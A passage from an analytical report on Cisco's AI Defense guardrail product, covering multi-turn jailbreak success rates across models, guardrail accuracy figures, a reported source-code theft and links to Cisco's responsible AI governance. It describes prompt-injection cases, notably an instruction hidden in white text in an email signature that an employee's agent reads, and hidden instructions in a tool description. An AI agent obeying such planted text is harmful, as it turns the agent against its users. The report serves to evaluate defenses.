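| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 times |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 times |
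| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 times |

On average, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with single prompts and 64% of the time in conversations. Chang and colleagues described the increase as two to ten times, but in their own figures it ranges from 1.7 to 8.5 times. Even so, the increase is large, and it gives the furniture shop a good reason to test whole conversations.

Their explanation for the differences between models is weaker. They attribute Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety, but this version of Gemma has about one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the Llama model has 70 billion. A very small model may simply be worse at following a long conversation or giving a useful answer to a harmful request.

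*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) extended the work to 15 closed models in May 2026, with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 conversational attacks. The conversational attacks succeeded 7.89% of the time against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and 88.30% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, the lowest and highest rates. This time, conversational attacks weren't always more successful than single prompts. Against all three Amazon models, their success rate was 26 to 35 percentage points lower.

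In Cisco's tests, switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. The shop could therefore get this improvement by changing a setting in the model it already uses, before buying any outside filter. It would still need to check whether the setting adds cost or delay, and many attacks would still succeed under the same test conditions.

Conley and Chang state that they measured base models, not finished products with filters, and Cisco likewise tests models without guardrails for its public security leaderboard. These results show why a company might need protection, but not that AI Defense provides it. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. Chang and colleagues say their findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions".

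### How accurate are the guardrails?

Only one test from outside Cisco of how well the guardrails detect hostile prompts and avoid false alarms appears to be public. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026), published by the AI consultancy ML6, compared guardrails on 80,000 prompts in Dutch. AI Defense had the highest F1 score, 0.845. F1 combines recall (the share of hostile prompts caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are real), and is high only when both are high.

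Cisco reports recall of 0.843 and precision of 0.847, which means the filter missed about 16% of the hostile prompts and about 15% of its alarms were false. It did well compared with the other guardrails in the test, but a filter that misses about one attempt in six is not much of an obstacle to an attacker who can try several times.

Precision would also be lower on ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. If a tenth of the test prompts were hostile, to take an illustrative figure, the filter would have wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, only about 5% of its alarms would be real on the furniture shop's traffic, with one hostile prompt in a thousand. The actual share could be higher, because ordinary questions about sofas are probably easier to classify than benchmark prompts. Sendín found that the hardest cases involved context, such as frustrated users and indirect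 intent, and recommended that organizations test guardrails in their own languages and domains.

A competitor's product scored an F1 of only 0.453 on the benchmark, with a recall of 0.327 and a precision of 0.737, mainly because it missed two-thirds of the attacks. Cisco blamed the low score on false alarms, but even with none, the product's F1 would have been only 0.49.

Cisco has also published charts of detection against false alarms in different languages. Mehta requested this kind of information in January 2025, although Cisco produced it itself. The shop cannot learn from these charts or from a Dutch benchmark of prompts how reliably AI Defense recognizes a harmful chain of tool calls, the task Cisco has been adding features for since February 2026.

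Research on other defenses suggests that short tests may be unreliable. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one defense leaked secrets in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds but in 3.8% over 277 rounds. A separate filter on the model's output stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks.

### The reported theft of source code

Attackers reportedly stole some of AI Defense's source code in 2026. According to a BleepingComputer report summarized in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), they compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used credentials stolen through it to enter Cisco's development environment. They copied more than 300 private code repositories. SC Media, also relaying BleepingComputer, named AI Defense among the affected products and said the incident had been contained. As of 8 April, Hartman had found no public statement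 from Cisco about a related extortion claim.

The stolen code could help the attackers look for weaknesses in AI Defense, though how much depends on what the repositories contained. The theft doesn't mean that they altered the product or reached the systems it protects. The attack came through an ordinary development tool rather than through the model files and MCP servers that AI Defense scans for its customers.

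## How Cisco connects the product to its own AI governance

Cisco has seldom publicly linked AI Defense to its Responsible AI Framework, and it made its strongest statement of the link in a corporate report rather than in the product's own documents. In the January 2025 launch release, Cisco mentioned neither the framework nor the Responsible AI Committee, but cited its work on outside security standards, including those of the US standards agency NIST. The omission doesn't prove much, since companies don't usually discuss internal policy in a product launch, though Cisco apparently didn't need those policies to sell AI Defense.

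In a June 2025 blog post, a recent Cisco recruit called the framework "a central pillar of the business" (Cisco, 2025). Most of the post is about whether companies should run AI in the cloud or on their own premises, and AI Defense appears only as a hashtag at the end.

Cisco makes the connection most clearly in its Purpose Report for fiscal 2025, which ended in July 2025. On a page about responsible AI, Cisco describes its principles, framework and impact assessments, then presents AI Defense as "a powerful example of responsible AI in action". It doesn't explain which of its six principles the product exemplifies. It says AI Defense makes innovation "both faster and safer", but that describes the product's effect on innovation and doesn't show that Cisco built it responsibly.

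Readers also have few ways to check the claim. Cisco hired an outside firm to check some of the report's greenhouse gas figures, but mentions no such check on responsible AI. It sets numerical goals for training, employee participation and the environment, and admits that it missed its goal of 50% recycled plastic in its products, reaching 45%. It sets no measurable goal for responsible AI.

Cisco does not appear to have published a Purpose Report for fiscal 2026 yet. On 18 August 2026, a few days after announcing its results for that year, it was still publishing extracts from the 2025 report (Cisco, 2026).

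Cisco's Responsible AI page did not mention AI Defense in September 2026. Cisco writes there that it brings its principles to life as "active controls", and AI Defense would have been an obvious example because it filters prompts. The page instead mentions technical notes on the AI models in Cisco's collaboration products.

Singh's *Shailaja Shankar on Cisco’s approach to AI-driven cybersecurity* is an undated interview in the Indian outlet DataQuest with Cisco's senior vice president of security engineering. Shankar referred to the framework when explaining how Cisco develops AI, and to AI Defense when explaining what Cisco offers customers. When Singh asked about bias and transparency, she talked about training data, impact assessments and oversight by senior staff, and did not mention AI Defense. This distinction between the framework and the product is more informative than the Purpose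 Report's slogan, and probably more accurate.

### Did Cisco review AI Defense under its own rules?

Cisco wrote in the Purpose Report that it performs an AI Impact Assessment before it provides AI to anyone. AI Defense contains language models and classifiers, so if Cisco followed this rule, it assessed the product. Cisco doesn't confirm this in any of the documents above, or state whether the Responsible AI Committee reviewed AI Defense.

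The committee's job is to review "sensitive or high-risk" uses of AI, and AI Defense arguably qualifies. Its filters read what people type into AI tools, which may include questions about their health or complaints about their managers, and its red teaming service runs automated attacks. A review committee might well have imposed the limits on Claude Mythos testing that Narcisi reported, but the product team could also have set them.

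### CIRCUIT: the seller as a user

The most concrete link between the product and Cisco's own AI is CIRCUIT, the company's internal AI assistant. Cisco released it in April 2023, nearly two years before it announced AI Defense, because employees had started using tools like ChatGPT and the company feared its data would end up in public training sets. In an undated post, Cisco says the first version audited prompts and removed personal information before processing them. Cisco therefore had basic guardrails before it bought Robust Intelligence.

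CIRCUIT now connects employees to several language models, internal documents, and agents and MCP servers built by teams across the company. Cisco uses AI Defense to scan employees' prompts and the MCP servers' tools for malicious code and hidden threats. The scanning matters because some prompts leave the company. Sujith Joseph, an engineer who works on CIRCUIT, describes removing sensitive data before a prompt goes to "a public AI model", although Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, has called the system "on-prem".

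Cisco's *Securing Agentic AI at Enterprise Scale* (2026), an announcement for an October webinar, says the company protects CIRCUIT with both AI Defense and DefenseClaw, its open-source toolkit for securing agents. The speakers were Joseph and a product marketer for AI Defense, so Cisco evidently also uses the deployment to sell the product.

CIRCUIT is a large deployment, though Cisco's figures for it are hard to reconcile. Cisco's *From AI Experiments to 90% Adoption* reports more than 100,000 users, but the company had only 86,200 employees at the end of fiscal 2025, so the count presumably includes contractors or people who have since left. Cisco's *Signals in the Noise* uses a narrower measure and reports more than 68,000 average monthly active users.

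The prompt counts are harder to reconcile. In a July slide deck, *The Probabilistic Age*, Siroky (2026) appears to report 35 million user prompts in a year. Four weeks later, in Cisco's *Q4FY26 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Robbins reported more than 75 million prompts in a single quarter. Robbins was probably counting something broader, perhaps including requests that agents send by themselves. Siroky's slides also list 227 million requests to language models, an average of about 57 million a quarter, which is closer to Robbins's number.

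Cisco's published results for CIRCUIT concern productivity. In the undated post, 73% of users reported being more productive, and the average time saved was five hours a week. Cisco gives no figures there for attacks stopped, leaks missed or harmless prompts blocked, but it does report about 156,000 interactions a day. If the guardrails wrongly flagged 1% of them, for example, they would interrupt about 1,560 harmless requests a day, and employees would surely complain. Cisco's IT staff therefore probably have a good idea of the real rate, which Cisco could publish without asking any customer's permission.

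Even without those numbers, the deployment is modest evidence in the product's favor, since Cisco trusts AI Defense with its own employees' prompts. It is weaker evidence that the product is connected to the Responsible AI Framework. In *From AI Experiments to 90% Adoption*, Cisco describes CIRCUIT as "aligned with our Responsible AI Principles" but does not mention AI Defense, and its post describing the AI Defense guardrails does not mention the principles. In *Cisco outlines enterprise approach to scaling AI adoption*, Tarre (2026) reported that CIRCUIT was aligned with Cisco's "responsible AI framework". This is a stronger claim than Cisco made, because the framework includes assessments and oversight, while the principles only set out aims.

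#### Personal agents for employees

Cisco is also giving its employees a personal agent called MyAgent. In *How Cisco Secures Personal AI Assistants for 90,000 Employees* (Bronsdon, 2026), DJ Sampath puts the number of agents at more than 90,000. People usually connect such an agent to their email first, and Sampath described an attack that exploits this. An attacker sends an email with a prompt injection in white text at the bottom of the signature. The employee sees blank space, but the agent reads the instruction.

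Cisco's IT team set conditions before the rollout. It wanted to secure every prompt in and out, run each agent in a suitable sandbox, keep each person's agent separate, check the "skills" (packaged instructions) that people bring in, and scan the tools that agents call. Cisco also uses Secure Access to block agent features in unapproved products.

This is practical governance, in which people inside the company set requirements that a rollout had to meet. Several of the requirements match functions of AI Defense, but Sampath credited them to the IT team rather than to the Responsible AI Committee. They all concern security or keeping people's data separate, and none covers whether an agent treats people fairly or which tasks employees shouldn't give it.

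### Two frameworks with similar names

In December 2025, Cisco published a second framework, which made the relationship between product and governance harder to follow. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) classifies threats, with separate parts for attacks through MCP, supply chain threats and harmful content. AI Defense uses this classification in its test reports. The Responsible AI Framework, by contrast, sets out procedures and duties for Cisco's own staff.

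Suppose a tester finds that the furniture shop's bot obeys a hidden instruction in the courier company's tool description. The Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework helps the tester name and classify the weakness so that another tester would record it the same way. If the shop had rules like Cisco's Responsible AI Framework, they would determine who assesses the bot, who decides whether it may keep issuing refunds, and who handles customer complaints.

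The threat classification overlaps somewhat with governance, because the report also connects it to policy frameworks and AI regulations. A compliance officer could use those connections to work out which legal duty a failed test might affect. But AI Defense can label every result with the threat classification without anyone having applied the Responsible AI Framework.

### The six principles and the product

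The table below compares Cisco's principles and main procedures with what AI Defense could do for a company with similar rules. The comparison is the author's own, not Cisco's. The product functions come mainly from Cisco's launch release, its data sheet and slides for a 2025 technical event. The slides list Cisco's guardrails, including filters for personal data, hate speech and specialized advice (Cisco, 2025).

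| Principle or procedure | What the product can automate | What it can supply evidence for | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Listing the AI systems in use | Which systems customers may need to know about | Telling customers when and how they are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | Blocking hate speech and some other harmful text | How often a model produces such text in tests | Whether decisions treat groups fairly, and what to do if they don't |
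| Accountability | Recording tests and alerts | What a system did, and which policy applied | Who answers for harm |
| Privacy | Detecting and blocking personal, health and payment data | Attempted leaks | Whether to collect the data at all |
| Security | Attack tests, scans and filters | Known weaknesses and blocked attacks | How much access to grant and how much risk to accept |
| Reliability | Repeating tests after a change, and blocking off-topic requests | Whether a new version is easier to abuse | Whether the answers are good enough for the purpose |
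| AI Impact Assessment | Finding systems that nobody submitted | Models, outside components and weaknesses | Intended and unintended uses, and effects on human rights |
| Committee review | Nothing | Test reports for members to read | Whether the use should go ahead |
| Incident handling | Raising alerts and blocking some attacks | What happened before and during the incident | Complaints that trigger no alert, and remedies |

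The product helps most with security and a good deal with privacy. Fairness is the largest gap, because a guardrail inspects individual messages, while unfair treatment often shows up only when someone compares many decisions. Suppose the furniture shop lets its bot decide who may pay in instalments. Of 1,000 applicants from each of two districts, the bot refuses 100 from the first and 300 from the second. Every refusal is polite, accurate about the shop's terms and free of personal data, so none contains anything for the guardrail to block.

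To find the problem, somebody has to count refusals by district and judge whether the difference has a legitimate cause, such as applicants' payment records. Even a legitimate-looking cause may stand in for something the shop shouldn't consider. Such a filter would also have missed the Webex background fault.

Testing also can't settle the human rights question of whether a system should be built at all. For example, an employer might want an AI system that watches its staff through their webcams and guesses who is unhappy. AI Defense could help keep intruders out of the system and stop it from leaking names. Better protection would make the test report look more reassuring, even though the employer perhaps shouldn't have built the system.

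### Is AI Defense an extension of governance?

The argument for calling AI Defense a governance tool is that written rules are weak on their own. A committee can't assess a chatbot it doesn't know about, but AI asset discovery can find it. An assessment also describes a system as it was on a particular day, while the filter keeps working after developers change the model. If a bank's committee approved an assistant on condition that it never gives investment advice, staff could use Policy Studio to enforce that condition in every conversation and report back on how often the assistant broke it.

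If security chiefs are increasingly responsible for AI governance, it also makes sense to build governance into the tools they already use. The evidence here for this trend is indirect. Shankar, a security executive, answered DataQuest's questions about bias and accountability, and she advised companies to set up an AI governance framework and invest in AI security. If the trend is real, it carries a risk, because a security chief with a strong tool for stopping attacks and no comparable tool for fairness will probably spend more time on attacks than on fairness.

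Cisco acquired much of AI Defense's technology when it bought Robust Intelligence, and Shankar called another acquisition, Valtix, "integral" to the product's cloud protection. Cisco's framework is very unlikely to have shaped methods that Robust Intelligence developed on its own. This is a good objection to any suggestion that AI Defense grew out of Cisco's principles. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the product can help enforce those principles, because that depends on how the product works rather than who developed it.

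A more serious objection is that security is only one of Cisco's six responsible AI principles. A company that treats AI Defense as its responsible AI program may cover security and much of privacy but neglect the other principles.

Cisco also profits from the association. In his August 2026 remarks, Robbins reported that more than 1,500 customers had bought Cisco's newer security products, including AI Defense, in one quarter, and that adoption of AI Defense was growing. He gave no separate revenue figure for it. Customers who believe that buying the product is a way to practice responsible AI have another reason to buy it, and the product makes Cisco's principles look more concrete. This commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to ask for more evidence than a sentence in a Purpose Report.

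Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "governance", which the trade press was using in a narrower sense by 2026. In the UC Today article *AI Defense: Cisco Launches Features to Strengthen AI Governance and Control*, McCann (2026) used it for visibility and control over agents. The MCP Catalog, for example, was to give companies "better governance" over the outside services their agents use. In that sense, the furniture shop governs its agent by listing the agent's tools and restricting what it can do with them, and AI Defense is plainly a governance product. Under rules like Cisco's Responsible AI Framework, the shop would also have to govern itself. Its managers would decide whether software should refuse refunds at all, and a customer with a complaint could reach a manager.
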